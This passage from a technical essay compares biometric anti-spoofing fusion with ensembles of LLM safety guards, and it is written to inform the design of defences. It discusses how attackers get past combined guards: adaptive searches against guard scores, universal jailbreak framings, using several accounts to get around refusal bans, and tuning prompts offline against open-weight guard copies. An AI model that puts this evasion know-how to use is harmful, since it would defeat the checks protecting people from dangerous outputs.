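| 1.5 and 1.5 | 74% | 66% | 58% |
| 0 and 0 | 99% | 99% | 99% |

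The second and third rows both have a total reduction of three points. The sum misses 58% in both because it depends only on the total. Block-on-any misses 33% when the whole reduction falls on one guard but 74% when both guards share it, because neither guard is then likely to reach its threshold. Block-on-any's value as a defence against spoofing therefore depends on the attack leaving at least one guard mostly unaffected.

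The biometric evidence gives some reason to expect that one attack will shift the scores of several guards together. Biggio and colleagues found that one way of making fakes, such as casting fingers in latex, moved scores by a similar proportion across different sensors, matching algorithms and groups of users. Different materials had very different effects on the same system, so the strength of the attack depended mostly on how the fake was made. One latex finger would probably mislead two algorithms that examined it, and one prompt may similarly mislead two guards.

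The comparison with guards is inexact because those matchers all compared the fake with the same kind of reference, while guards can differ in training data and in what they are meant to detect. An attacker who tunes a prompt against one guard may also exploit a quirk that the others lack. Leong's attacks on one classifier seldom got past the best second one, so the biometric assumption that only one detector is fooled was roughly right there. An attacker who tunes a prompt against the whole system has a strong reason to lower every guard's score.

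Rewriting a prompt can also raise a guard's score. An encoding that hides dangerous words from one guard might raise the score from another that searches for hidden text. If it lowers guard 1's average from 3 to 0 but raises guard 2's from 3 to 4, block-on-any misses only 7.7% of the rewritten prompts, compared with 11% without rewriting. Summing the scores still misses more than it did without rewriting, at 31%.

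Developers can measure these effects by taking harmful requests, applying one rewriting method at a time and recording every guard's score before and after. If the method lowers one score and leaves the others unchanged, the single-spoof results are a reasonable guide. If the scores fall together, the attack is better treated as spoofing every trait at once, and an additional guard will help only if the same rewriting leaves its score high.

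## Fusion rules built and tested with attacks in mind

Putting a floor on scores or taking their median limits the damage from a fake without any estimate of how common fakes are or how well they score. Most defences designed for multibiometric systems use such estimates. Fumera, Marcialis and colleagues (2014), in *Multimodal Anti-spoofing in Biometric Recognition Systems*, describe these defences as special fusion rules based on assumptions about the scores that fakes receive. How well the rules work depends on whether those assumptions are right.

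### Treating impostors as a mixture

The likelihood ratio rule let in many fake fingers because its designers had estimated impostors' scores only from people presenting their own traits. The obvious remedy is to include the other kinds of impostor. In a system that matches a face and a fingerprint, some impostors present their own traits, some fake the finger, some fake the face and some fake both. If π_g is the share of impostors in group g, then

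p(s₁, s₂ | impostor) = Σ π_g × p(s₁ | g) × p(s₂ | g), summed over the groups

The distribution for genuine users stays the same. The system divides the genuine probability by this mixture and accepts if the ratio is high enough. Multiplying the two scores' probabilities within a group assumes that a fake affects only the matcher for the trait it imitates.

For guards, the mixture describes harmful prompts, so it goes in the numerator. Take the two equal guards again, and suppose that a share r of harmful prompts fools one of them, equally often guard 1 and guard 2. A fooled guard gives these prompts the same scores as benign ones. If L₁ and L₂ are the guards' separate likelihood ratios, the combined ratio is

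Λ = (1 − r) L₁L₂ + (r/2)(L₁ + L₂)

Ranking prompts by Λ is the same as ranking them by

(L₁ + a)(L₂ + a), where a = r / (2(1 − r))

So the assumption about attacks simply adds a constant to each guard's ratio before multiplying. However innocent a prompt looks to guard 1, its factor cannot fall below a. This is a gradual version of the floor on scores, and the assumed share of attacks determines its height. With false blocks held at 1%, the share of harmful prompts missed is:

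| Assumed share of harmful prompts that fool one guard | No attack | Guard 1's scores centred on 0 | Guard 1's scores centred on −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain sum of scores) | 2.8% | 58% | 99% |
| 10% | 3.2% | 39% | 48% |
| 50% | 4.9% | 34% | 37% |

Assuming even a few attacks when designing the rule removes much of the weakness with little downside. The rule also performs fairly well in the last column, where the fooled guard's scores are far lower than the rule was designed for.

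Adding a group of prompts that completely fool both guards would not help, because their scores would have the same distribution as those of benign prompts. The group would add the same constant to every prompt's Λ and leave the ranking unchanged.

### Choosing the shares and the fake scores

Ordinary data do not show how common each kind of attack is or what scores the fakes get, so the designer has to supply both. The published rules differ mainly in how they do this.

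The extended likelihood ratio rule of Rodrigues and colleagues takes into account how hard each trait is to fake. Suppose 30% of impostors try a fake, split equally between faking the finger, the face and both. If half of the fake fingers and a fifth of the fake faces fail, then 6% of impostors succeed with only a fake finger, 12% with only a fake face and 4% with both. The remaining 78% score like ordinary impostors. The rule assumes that a successful fake scores exactly like the real trait. (Rodrigues and colleagues also proposed a rule based on fuzzy logic.)

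The uniform version treats every score in the range as equally likely for a fake, since it uses no knowledge of how fakes score. Biggio and colleagues proposed a third version, the α-likelihood ratio rule, which takes its fake scores from a model fitted to actual fakes.

### Simulating fakes as a random blend

Real fakes in earlier tests scored somewhere between an impostor's own trait and the genuine one. Biggio and colleagues therefore simulate a fake's score as

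fake score = α × genuine score + (1 − α) × impostor score

They draw the genuine and impostor scores at random from real data, and draw α from a beta distribution. The fake's score rises in proportion to α, from the impostor score at α = 0, where the fake is useless, to the genuine score at α = 1, where it is a perfect copy. If the genuine score is 0.8, the impostor score is 0.1 and α is 0.4, the fake scores 0.38.

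An earlier version of the model used the same α for every fake, but it could not reproduce the long tail of fake fingerprints that score almost like real ones. Letting α vary solved this. The designer needs only the mean and standard deviation of α, which follow from the means and variances of the genuine, impostor and fake scores. The fitted values fell into clusters:

| Fakes | Mean of α | Standard deviation of α | Share of fakes with α above 0.5 |
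|---|---|---|---|
| Fingers: alginate, silicone (2009 data) | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.3% |
| Fingers: gelatin | 0.23 | 0.20 | 12% |
| Fingers: latex, silicone (2011 data) | 0.40 | 0.26 | 36% |
| Faces: personal photos, 3D masks | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.01% |
| Faces: printed photos | 0.78 | 0.19 | 90% |
| Faces: photos on a screen | 0.91 | 0.11 | 99% |

The spread of scores matters as much as the mean. Latex fingers and personal photos move the average score by about the same proportion, but over a third of the fingers in the latex cluster get more than halfway to a genuine score, while almost none of the photos do. Silicone appears in both the weakest and the strongest fingerprint clusters, so the material alone does not determine how good the fakes are.

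To predict the effect of unseen attacks, Biggio and colleagues ran the simulation for many combinations of mean and spread, which gave a range of possible error rates for each fusion rule. They then tested newer fake fingers and faces that they had not used to build the model, and the measured error rates nearly always fell within the predicted ranges.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the bands extend from useless fakes to nearly perfect copies, and almost any fake that helps an impostor would fall within them. The model also fitted the shape of the new fakes' score distributions, which is better evidence. A designer can use the band to see how bad an attack could get and which matcher the system depends on most, but not how likely any particular attack is.

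### What the attack-aware rules achieved

Biggio and colleagues also used the simulated scores to train a support vector machine, which they call the α-SVM. For each impostor in the training data, they randomly chose no attack (with probability 1/2), a fake finger (1/4) or a fake face (1/4). If they chose a fake, they replaced the score from the corresponding matcher with a simulated one from the strongest cluster. The SVM then learned a boundary between genuine users and this altered set of impostors.

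They compared this with the three likelihood ratio rules in the same experiment as the standard rules, again rejecting 2% of genuine users. The table shows the percentage of impostors accepted, with the plain product rule for comparison. The overall rates give half the weight to ordinary impostors and a quarter to each kind of fake:

| Rule | Own finger and face | Fake finger | Fake face | Simulated strong fake finger | Simulated strong fake face | Overall, real fakes | Overall, simulated fakes |
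|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended likelihood ratio | 0.4 | 49.8 | 4.0 | 47.4 | 55.1 | 13.7 | 25.8 |
| Uniform likelihood ratio | 0.1 | 47.4 | 5.2 | 45.9 | 55.1 | 13.2 | 25.3 |
| α-likelihood ratio | 0.1 | 31.9 | 3.3 | 35.5 | 43.0 | 8.8 | 19.7 |
| α-SVM | 0.0 | 17.9 | 19.1 | 25.0 | 30.7 | 9.3 | 14.0 |
| Product | 0.0 | 23.4 | 4.9 | 30.6 | 37.9 | 7.1 | 17.1 |

Two of the rules designed to resist fakes did worse than the ordinary likelihood ratio rule, which accepted 38% of fake fingers and had an overall rate of 10.2%. Biggio and colleagues attribute this to the assumption that fakes are perfect copies. With more realistic simulated scores, the α-likelihood ratio rule did better than the ordinary one, but only moderately.

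The α-SVM stopped more fake fingers than any other rule, but it accepted 19% of fake faces. That figure had a standard deviation of 29.5 percentage points over 25 runs, so the rule must have resisted fake faces well in some runs and failed badly in others. A designer choosing from the simulated results would have picked the α-SVM. On the real fakes, the product rule had the lowest overall rate, although it needs no training and was not designed to resist spoofing. The differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so the experiment doesn't establish which of the two rules is better.

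#### Why the shape of the boundary matters

The success of the product rule has a geometric explanation. If the two match scores are the axes of a graph, genuine users cluster in the corner where both are high and ordinary impostors where both are low. Almost nobody in ordinary data has one high and one low score. An impostor with one good fake falls in this nearly empty area, but a rule trained on ordinary data can accept or reject scores there with hardly any effect on its measured error rates.

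Biggio and colleagues argue that fusion rules resist fakes better when they draw their boundary closely around the genuine users instead of the impostors. The product rule does this when the scores have suitable distributions, as they did here. A trained rule can adapt its boundary to other distributions.

With the tighter boundary, as with the minimum rule, holding false rejects at 2% means accepting more ordinary impostors. The extended rule accepted 0.4% of them, and the uniform and α-likelihood ratio rules each accepted 0.1%. All three rules exceed NIST's limit of 0.01% for ordinary impostors, though their rates are low next to the spoofing figures.

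### Adding a detector for fakes

A system can also check directly whether a trait is fake. Liveness detection looks for signs of life, such as a blink, or for texture flaws left by printing and re-photographing a face. In *Increase the Security of Multibiometric Systems by Incorporating a Spoofing Detection Algorithm*, Marasco, Johnson and colleagues (2011) combined a face with three fingerprints and ignored the match score of any sample the detector classified as fake. They report that this made the system robust when an impostor had faked only some of the traits.

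The cost depends on how the designer combines the detector with the matcher. Chingovska, Anjos and Marcel, in *Anti-spoofing in action*, tested this on photos and videos of 50 people's faces. The face matcher alone made almost no ordinary errors but accepted 91.5% of the fakes. They added a liveness detector that analyses how the texture of the face changes over time, and combined the two in four ways:

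| Combination | Ordinary error (average of false accepts and false rejects) | Fake faces accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher alone | 0.14% | 91.5% |
| Accept only if both accept (AND) | 6.5% | 4.0% |
| Sum of scores | 7.8% | 3.6% |
| Logistic regression, straight boundary | 2.8% | 9.0% |
| Logistic regression, curved boundary | 1.5% | 13.7% |

Under AND, a second check cannot admit any impostor whom the matcher rejects, so nearly all of the 6.5% must come from rejected genuine users. That means the system rejected about 13% of genuine users, compared with 0.24% for the matcher alone and 1.8% with the curved boundary. For AND, Chingovska and colleagues set each system's threshold at its own equal error rate, but for the other three combinations they set a single threshold using only genuine users and ordinary impostors. The rules therefore also differ in strictness, and the table shows a range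 of trade-offs more than a ranking. The choice of detector mattered too, as the curved boundary let in 40% of the fakes when used with a detector that analyses motion instead of texture.

False alarms from liveness detectors add up when a system checks several samples. Wild and colleagues used four fingers and a face, with detectors that were right about 85% of the time. Rejecting a person if any of the five samples looked fake gave an equal error rate of about 22%. They got much better results by extending their compromise between the median and the sum, which drops outlying samples, to match and liveness scores together. The equal error rate was then 0.47% without fakes and 1.8% when all five samples were fake. The second figure must be due mostly to the liveness scores, because with five fakes there are no genuine samples to make the fakes outliers. The fakes in training and testing came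 from similar sources, so a new kind of fake could cause more errors.

#### Why match and liveness scores should not simply be added

Summing the scores works poorly against ordinary impostors because the matcher and the liveness detector measure different things. An impostor presenting their own face is alive, so the liveness detector gives a high score, which can offset a poor match score in the sum.

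Wang, Kinnunen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting and Improving Scoring Fusion for Spoofing-aware Speaker Verification*, worked out the correct rule for voice recognition, where the fakes are synthetic copies of a person's voice. There are three possibilities: the speaker is the right person, a different person or a fake. If all errors cost the same, the system should accept only if

P(right person) > P(different person) + P(fake)

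Adding the two log likelihood ratios instead tests whether P(right person)² exceeds P(different person) × P(fake). Suppose these probabilities are 30%, 65% and 5%, respectively. This rule accepts the speaker, because 0.09 is more than 0.0325, even though the speaker is probably someone else. The low probability of a fake offsets the high probability of a different person.

The correct rule requires calibrated scores and an assumed share of fakes among impostors. Wang and colleagues suggest choosing that share by trial on development data. In their experiments, the rule did better than summing the log likelihood ratios. It also did better than multiplying the two scores after converting them to probabilities, a method that *A Probabilistic Fusion Framework for Spoofing Aware Speaker Verification* (2022) had found much better than adding them.

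Guards that look for different kinds of harm should follow the same principle. Suppose guard 1 detects requests about biological weapons and guard 2 detects requests for cyberattacks. If each request belongs to at most one category, and each guard's ratio compares its own category with benign requests, the odds of harm are

odds = (prior odds of a weapons request) × L₁ + (prior odds of a cyberattack) × L₂

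Here the ratios are added, because multiplying them would treat a cyber guard's failure to flag a virus recipe as evidence that the recipe is safe. Multiplication is right only when both guards check for the same kind of harm and their errors are independent.

A jailbreak detector is the guard most like a liveness detector, since it looks for signs of manipulation rather than harm. A plainly worded request for a weapon contains no jailbreak, so the detector may give it a low score, and adding the guards' scores together could let that low score cancel another guard's alarm. The two detectors differ in that a genuine user has no reason to present a latex finger, whereas plenty of people have innocent reasons to write in code, set up a role-play or ask a model to ignore earlier instructions.

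### Testing each kind of attack separately

The usual two error rates are not enough to evaluate a system with a liveness detector. Hadid, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Biometrics systems under spoofing attack*, recommend testing such a system four ways: with and without the detector, each with and without attacks. Only the test with the detector and without attacks shows how many genuine users the detector turns away. In their example, a face system accepted between 40% and 80% of fakes at most settings. A liveness detector that wrongly flagged 5% of genuine users reduced the share of fakes accepted to about 5%.

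The results also depend on which fakes the tester tries. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the international standard for such tests, warns that error rates measured on one set of fakes do not apply to another. It estimates that existing materials alone could produce tens of thousands of kinds of fake fingerprint, counting differences in thickness, moisture and mixture. A kind, or "species", is a set of fakes made by the same method, whichever person they imitate. The 2017 edition called for rating each species separately. It also noted that any success rate above zero proves only that the fake can work, since a more skilled tester might succeed more often.

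The standard gives an example of how an average can mislead. Two systems face ten species of fake. System 1 always stops nine of them and never stops the tenth, so it detects 90% of attacks. System 2 detects 85% of every species. System 1 has the better average, but an attacker who finds the tenth species can get in every time. If the attacker makes 100 attempts, trying each species in turn and staying with one that works, at least 91 succeed against System 1 and about 15 against System 2.

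An overall rate is still useful for choosing one system, as long as the designer states the assumed mix of attacks. For Biggio and colleagues' measure, this is

overall false accept rate = Σ (share of impostors in group g) × (false accept rate for group g)

The ranking can depend on these shares. When fake fingers and fake faces are equally common, the product rule beats the α-SVM on the real fakes. If more than about 72% of the fakes were fingers, the α-SVM would win. It would also win if the designer compared only each rule's worst rate, which is 19% for the α-SVM and 23% for the product rule. Readers can redo these comparisons only if the tester publishes a separate rate for each kind of attack. *Baseline Systems for the First Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification Challenge* (2022) uses one pooled error rate as its main measure but also reports separate rates for ordinary impostors and for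 spoofs.

### Applying these methods to guards

Training the combining rule on attacked scores should be easier for guards than for biometric systems. The scores that a developer records to measure how rewriting affects each guard can also serve as training data. Collecting them takes far less work than casting fingers in latex, so developers have less need to simulate them. Developers also don't have to assume that an attack affects only one detector, because every guard scores the same rewritten prompt. The combining rule can then learn which guards tend to fail together.

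The blend model itself is a poorer fit for guards because it keeps a fake's score between typical impostor and genuine scores. An attacker may be able to make a harmful prompt look more benign than ordinary benign prompts, so a developer who simulates attacks on guards should let α go above 1.

The assumed share of each attack is also harder to justify for a chatbot, because attackers switch methods once one stops working. By contrast, a fingerprint system designer's guess at how many impostors will carry a fake finger may stay roughly right for years. In the two-guard example, assuming a 10% share gave most of the available protection, so a developer probably gains more from including a plausible attack at all than from estimating its frequency precisely.

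The practice of reporting results by attack family applies to guards almost unchanged, with the rewriting method in place of the species. Guards' miss rates also differ widely between families, as later measurements show. To be 95% confident that a guard misses less than 1% of one family, a tester needs about 300 varied prompts from that family with no misses, so 20 families need about 6,000. The tester should also keep some whole families out of training, because testing on new prompts from a family that the combining rule has already seen shows little about how it handles unfamiliar methods.

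Drawing a close boundary around legitimate cases is harder for guards than for fingerprint systems. A fingerprint system stores a sample of the one finger it should accept, and genuine readings of that finger resemble one another. Benign prompts vary much more, and include homework, fiction, computer code and worried parents' questions about poisons. A close boundary means admitting a prompt only when every guard scores it as harmless. That works for most traffic, but a nurse's question about overdoses may get a high risk score from one guard and low scores from the others, which is also the pattern that an attack on a single guard produces.

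Hadid and colleagues suggest going further and modelling only genuine data, so that the system treats anything unfamiliar as a possible fake. They see this as a promising way to catch new kinds of attack. On a general chatbot, this method would also flag rare languages and unusual but harmless requests. It is more practical for a narrow service, such as a chatbot for taxi claims, where legitimate questions are similar and refusing an odd one does little harm.

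## Attackers who search against the whole fused system

An impostor with a latex finger relies on one fake. Two other kinds of attacker are harder to plan for. One uses the system's response to each input to improve the next. The other has taken over some of the detectors and decides what they report. People who attack chatbots mostly learn from responses.

### Finding a face and an iris from the match score

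Gomez-Barrero, Galbally and colleagues (2013), in *Multimodal Biometric Fusion*, tested an attacker who learns from responses on a system that combines a face with an iris. The attacking program had no picture of the victim. It bypassed the cameras, submitted made-up data directly to the matchers and used the fused score to improve its next attempt. It broke into all 170 accounts it attacked, under four fusion rules and at three thresholds. The rules differed only in how long they held out:

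| Rule | Equal error rate without attack | Average comparisons to break in, at a 0.1% false accept rate | At a 0.01% false accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.83% | 5,160 | 7,300 |
| Product | 0.91% | 5,220 | 7,340 |
| Maximum | 1.17% | 7,560 | 9,780 |
| Minimum | 5.41% | 4,320 | 5,660 |

The program defeated the minimum rule (the biometric AND) fastest. It soon stopped making progress on the iris, which takes many comparisons, and moved on to the face, which takes fewer. Gomez-Barrero and colleagues suggest the maximum rule where resistance to this attack matters more than accuracy. That would be risky for a system that also has to resist physical fakes, because under the maximum rule one good fake is enough to be accepted.

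Guessing with other people's faces and irises would sometimes have been quicker than using the program. At a false accept rate of 0.1%, about 1 stranger in 1,000 gets in, so an attacker with a large collection of them would need roughly 1,000 tries. Tightening the threshold to cut that rate to a tenth makes guessing take ten times as long, but it slowed the program by only 30% to 41%. A stricter threshold is therefore a weak defence against an attacker who can see scores.

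Giving the attacker less information should help more. Suppose two guards each independently miss 1 in 100 rewordings of a harmful request. An attacker who learns only whether the whole system refused needs about 10,000 tries on average. If the response also reveals which guard flagged the request, and the attacker can change the text for one guard without affecting the other, the attacker needs only about 100 tries per guard. That second condition is more likely to hold for a face and an iris, which are separate pieces of data, than for a single text. Still, a developer who hides the scores should also check that refusal messages and delays don't reveal which guard flagged the request.

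### Inputs that match many people

An attacker can also search for one input that works on many accounts. In *DeepMasterPrints* (2018), Bontrager, Roy and colleagues generated fingerprint images for this purpose. With the threshold set at a false match rate of 0.1%, one image matched about 23% of the people in a test dataset. Small sensors make the attack easier because they read only part of a fingertip and the system stores several partial prints for each user. In *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2021), Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf generated fewer than ten face images that together matched over 40% of the people in a public dataset.

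Both results are consistent with the measured false match rates. Those rates are averages over ordinary pairs of people, so they don't tightly limit how successful a deliberately constructed input can be.

Fusion makes these attacks less successful, but not enough. If the artificial fingerprint matches 23% of users and a small set of artificial faces matches 40%, an attacker could get into about 9% of accounts on a system that requires both, assuming the two kinds of match are independent. That rate is far above the 1 in 10,000 that NIST allows for ordinary impostors.

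The nearest equivalent for a guard is a universal jailbreak, a way of framing a request that works for many different harmful questions. A tester who finds a framing that gets past the guards should try it on many other questions, because a framing that works for hundreds is much more serious than one that works for a single question.

### Objects that escape both camera and lidar

Self-driving cars usually combine cameras with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. As with multibiometric systems, engineers expected this combination to resist attack because at least one sensor would still be right. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) challenged this with objects, such as a slightly misshapen traffic cone, designed so that both sensors' detectors overlook them. Changing an object's shape affects both sensors, whereas adding a sticker affects only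 the camera.

Attackers with full knowledge of the detection software hid three types of object in more than 91% of trials, using 100 recorded driving scenes for each type. Objects designed against one fusion algorithm also worked against others about 75% of the time. A 3D-printed version went undetected by a real lidar in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature set-up with both sensors, printed objects went undetected at 85% to 90% of 20 random positions. In a driving simulator, the car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs but never hit a normal one.

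An attacker can fool a system that fuses sensor data early by attacking only one sensor. *Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports attacks that altered only the camera input, although lidar contributes more to this kind of detection. Across six fusion models, the average detection score of a targeted object fell from 0.728 to 0.156. Most of these models merge features before making any decision, so false camera data can corrupt the merged features even when the lidar data are correct. Two of the models could fail to detect objects near an altered patch of background, while the others were vulnerable only when the alteration was on the object itself.

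The most informative experiment for guard ensembles is probably Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-OBJ*. Their attacker saw only the detectors' final outputs, including confidence scores, and used a language model to propose changes to a simulated pedestrian. One detector used the camera alone and the other combined camera and lidar. The researchers varied which detector's scores guided the search:

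| Scores that guided the search | Camera detector misses | Fusion detector misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary pedestrian) | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| None (random changes) | 14% | 35% | 14% |
| Camera detector only | 78% | 23% | 20% |
| Fusion detector only | 15% | 87% | 14% |
| Both detectors | 68% | 96% | 64% |

Objects tuned against one detector seldom escaped the other, so a tester who attacked the detectors one at a time would have judged the pair fairly safe. Tuning against both raised the rate of escaping both to 64%. "Both miss" is the miss rate under block-on-any.

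The search used 800 queries per object, where one query means showing the object to one detector from one of four angles. Joint success was already 37% after 200 queries, compared with 2.8% for random changes. The objects also worked fairly well on detectors the search had never queried. Joint success was 54% with a different camera detector and 66% with a different fusion detector.

These results come from simulation, at 50 moments from 10 driving scenes. The fusion detector also missed a fifth of ordinary simulated pedestrians, so it was not a strong detector in this setting. Both detectors use the camera, so they are less separate than two guards that read different inputs, though perhaps no less separate than two that read the same prompt.

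Other attacks create objects instead of hiding them. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) coordinated false camera and lidar signals, and its phantom vehicles and pedestrians registered as real in 342 of 400 attempts (85.5%). The detector that scored these attempts, PointPillars, uses only lidar data, so the result shows that the lidar half of the attack worked but doesn't show that the combined signals would fool a fused system.

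Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on car perception and found only six that attacked the fusion stage. Many studies of single-sensor attacks recommend fusion as the remedy without testing it.

### Sensors under enemy control

In a military network, an enemy might capture some sensors and make them send false reports. Vempaty, Tong and Varshney (2013) review research on this problem in *Distributed Inference with Byzantine Data*. The central question is how many sensors the enemy must capture before the fusion centre can no longer get any information from the sensors' reports.

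Suppose the enemy has captured a share α of the sensors, and the fusion centre knows this share but not which sensors it includes. Each sensor has detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, and a captured one reverses its verdict before sending it. The probability that a randomly chosen sensor reports a target is

(1 − α)d + α(1 − d) if a target is present

(1 − α)f + α(1 − f) if there is none

The difference between these two probabilities is (1 − 2α)(d − f), which is zero when α is one half. Half of all reports are then "present" whether or not a target exists, so the fusion centre can use only the prior odds. *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* proves that capturing a smaller share of the sensors cannot make the reports useless if captured sensors know only their own observations.

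An attacker who controls more than half of the sensors needs to reverse only some of their verdicts to make the reports uninformative. If 60% of the sensors reversed every verdict, the fusion centre could invert the reports and get useful information from them. To prevent this, those sensors would need to reverse about 83% of their verdicts, so that half of all verdicts are reversed.

Capturing a smaller share of the sensors still makes each report much weaker evidence. If sensors have a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, one report of a target normally multiplies the odds that a target is present by 9. With 30% of the sensors captured, it multiplies them by only 1.9.

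The 50% figure depends on what the captured sensors know. Marano, Matta and Tong (2009), in *Distributed Detection in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks*, assumed that they know whether a target is really there, which is unrealistic but gives a worst case. If they always report the opposite of the truth, the share needed to blind the fusion centre falls to

(d − f) / (1 + d − f)

For sensors as good as guard A in the Chair–Varshney example (90% detection, 1% false alarms), this is 47%. For sensors like guard B (60% and 5%), it is 35%, because weaker honest reports are easier to cancel out.

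*Distributed Inference with M-ary Quantized Data in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks* (2013) finds that security improves greatly when sensors send one of several levels instead of a single bit. If there are four levels and each captured sensor replaces its true level with one of the other three at random, the attacker needs to capture 75% of the sensors to make the reports uninformative, because every level is equally likely to arrive only at that share. This result assumes that the attacker doesn't know the thresholds between levels. An attacker who did know them could probably succeed with fewer sensors.

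Defending a network with captured sensors is difficult because applying the Chair–Varshney rule would require knowing which sensors send false reports and how often. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* therefore treats the problem as a game in which the attacker and defender each choose their best strategy without knowing the other's.

#### How a fooled guard differs from a captured sensor

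The 50% result does not apply to guards that an attacker has merely fooled. A captured sensor gives false reports on everything, so it raises false alarms as well as hiding targets, whereas a fooled guard fails only on the attacker's prompts.

Fooled guards weaken an ensemble much less than captured guards do. Suppose an ensemble consists of guards like A, and half of them never flag a certain kind of attack. A randomly chosen guard flags 45% of these attacks and still flags 1% of benign prompts, so a flag multiplies the odds of harm by 45. If half of the guards were instead captured and reversed every verdict, a flag would leave those odds unchanged. Fooled guards would have to make up almost 99% of the ensemble before a flag stopped raising the odds.

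In other respects, a fooled guard is a worse problem than a captured sensor. An attacker has to capture sensors one by one, but a single text can fool every guard that reads it. Some sensor networks detect sensors that send false data from their record of past reports, but this would not expose a fooled guard, whose record on ordinary traffic is good.

An attacker can also capture a guard outright, for example by tampering with its software or poisoning its training data. Under block-on-any, one captured guard could refuse all traffic but could not admit anything that the others flag. Refusing all traffic may suit an enemy who wants to cause as many errors as possible. *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* finds the strategy that adds the most errors to the reports when the enemy doesn't know the fusion rule. For guard A, with 1 harmful request in 1,000, that strategy is to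 flag everything. An attacker who wants a harmful answer would instead want the captured guard to flag nothing.

### Repeated attempts and how to limit them

If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 1% chance per try becomes 95% after 300 tries:

| Chance per try | 5 tries | 10 tries | 100 tries | 300 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
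| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 63% | 95% |
| 7% | 30% | 52% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |

If each try has a small, independent chance p of getting past the guard, an attacker needs about 3/p tries for a 95% chance of at least one success. A guard that misses a tenth as many attacks therefore only makes the attacker send ten times as many tries, which is little protection against a program that sends them automatically.

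Real attempts are rarely independent. Sending the same text to the same guard again usually gives the same verdict, and rewordings of one idea tend to fail together. But an attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the formula predicts, as the face and iris search did at the strict threshold.

Identity standards limit repeated attempts by counting failures. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* allow five consecutive failed biometric attempts, or ten if the system also checks for fakes. After that, the system must wait at least 30 seconds before each new attempt, and it must disable the biometric after 50 consecutive failures (100 with the check). The first and last rows of the table correspond to NIST's limits for the two kinds of impostor. At 0.01% per try, an ordinary impostor has only about a 1% chance of succeeding within 100 tries. At the recommended 7% limit for fakes,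 ten independent tries would succeed at least once about half the time, so counting failures protects much less against someone with a good fake.

AI services also limit how many requests an account can send, and they suspend accounts for misuse. These measures are weaker than NIST's. A thief needs to get into one particular account, so every failed attempt counts against that account, whoever makes it. Someone seeking a harmful answer can use any account, and can open another if banned. Rate limits also do little at this scale, because 300 requests at one a minute take only five hours.

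Suppose a service bans an account after five refusals, and each of an attacker's tries has a 1% chance of success. Each account then gives the attacker a 4.9% chance, so the attacker needs about 60 accounts for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. That many accounts are hard to open if each requires a phone number or a payment card, but not if each requires only an email address. The service should count all refusals rather than consecutive ones, because an attacker could reset a consecutive count by asking something harmless in between.

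Such bans would also affect some innocent users. With a false-block rate of 0.1%, someone who sends 1,000 benign requests has a 0.4% chance of five or more refusals if they occur at random. But refusals depend on what a user asks about. A toxicologist will get far more of them than a student of French, so a human should probably look at an account before the service closes it.

Limits on accounts don't restrict an attacker who can test texts on their own copy of a guard. Many guards have published weights, so anyone can run a copy and test millions of texts against it without the service noticing.

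### An adaptive test of single guards

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, measured what such practice can achieve. In a test from October 2026, they gave the attacker full access to a guard and to the model it protects, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The attacker then searched automatically for text that would evade that particular guard, with the same budget against each one. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that each guard detected:

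| Guard | Attack that ignores the guard | Attack adapted to the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 61.3% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 91.7% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 100% | 2% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 99.7% | 22% |
| LADE | 100% | 48% |

LADE, the researchers' own defence, checks the probabilities the protected model assigns to the first word or word fragment of its answer. It blocks the prompt if they resemble the pattern for known harmful requests.

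Llama Guard 3 caught one of the 50 harmful prompts in the adapted attack. With so few prompts, its true detection rate could be as high as about 11%, which is still far below the 100% it scored against the ordinary attack. Figures such as 61.3% and 99.7% are impossible with 50 prompts, so the middle column probably comes from a larger set. This difference hardly affects the conclusion for the three guards that had caught nearly everything. Their results against the ordinary attack did not predict how they would rank against the adapted one, since Llama Guard 3 and LADE had both scored 100%.

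The search could examine up to 25,600 candidate texts per prompt, which would take almost 18 days through a chatbot at one request a minute. It would also be less effective there, because the attacker in this test could see the internal workings of both models and a chatbot user can't. The result applies to an attacker who has copies of everything, which is realistic for guards with published weights but much less so for a company's private ones.

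Adding known evasions to LADE's reference examples helped only partly. The improved version detected 96% of attacks before the attacker adapted to it and 48% afterwards. In the same comparison, the original version fell to 24%, half its score in the main test, so results for one defence vary a good deal between runs. In a separate test, the extra examples raised the share of benign queries that LADE misclassified from 2.2% to 5.4%.

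These attacks each targeted a single guard, whereas an ensemble would force the attacker to get the same text past several guards. But staged attacks, which get past the layers of a defence one after another, have defeated whole guard pipelines.

#### What still constrains the attacker

A text that evades every guard helps the attacker only if the model also understands it and gives the harmful answer. When there is an output guard, the answer has to get past that too. If a tenth of rewordings pass the first guard, a tenth pass the second, a tenth still get a useful answer, and these requirements are independent, then 1 in 1,000 rewordings meets all three. The attacker would need about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of finding one.

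LADE reads the protected model's own response to the prompt, so an attacker has to change that response enough to avoid detection while still getting the model to help. Lee and colleagues think this constraint explains LADE's better result. A separate guard leaves the attacker freer to solve the two problems independently. The same idea favours probes and output guards over another classifier that reads only the prompt, although the experiment did not test either.

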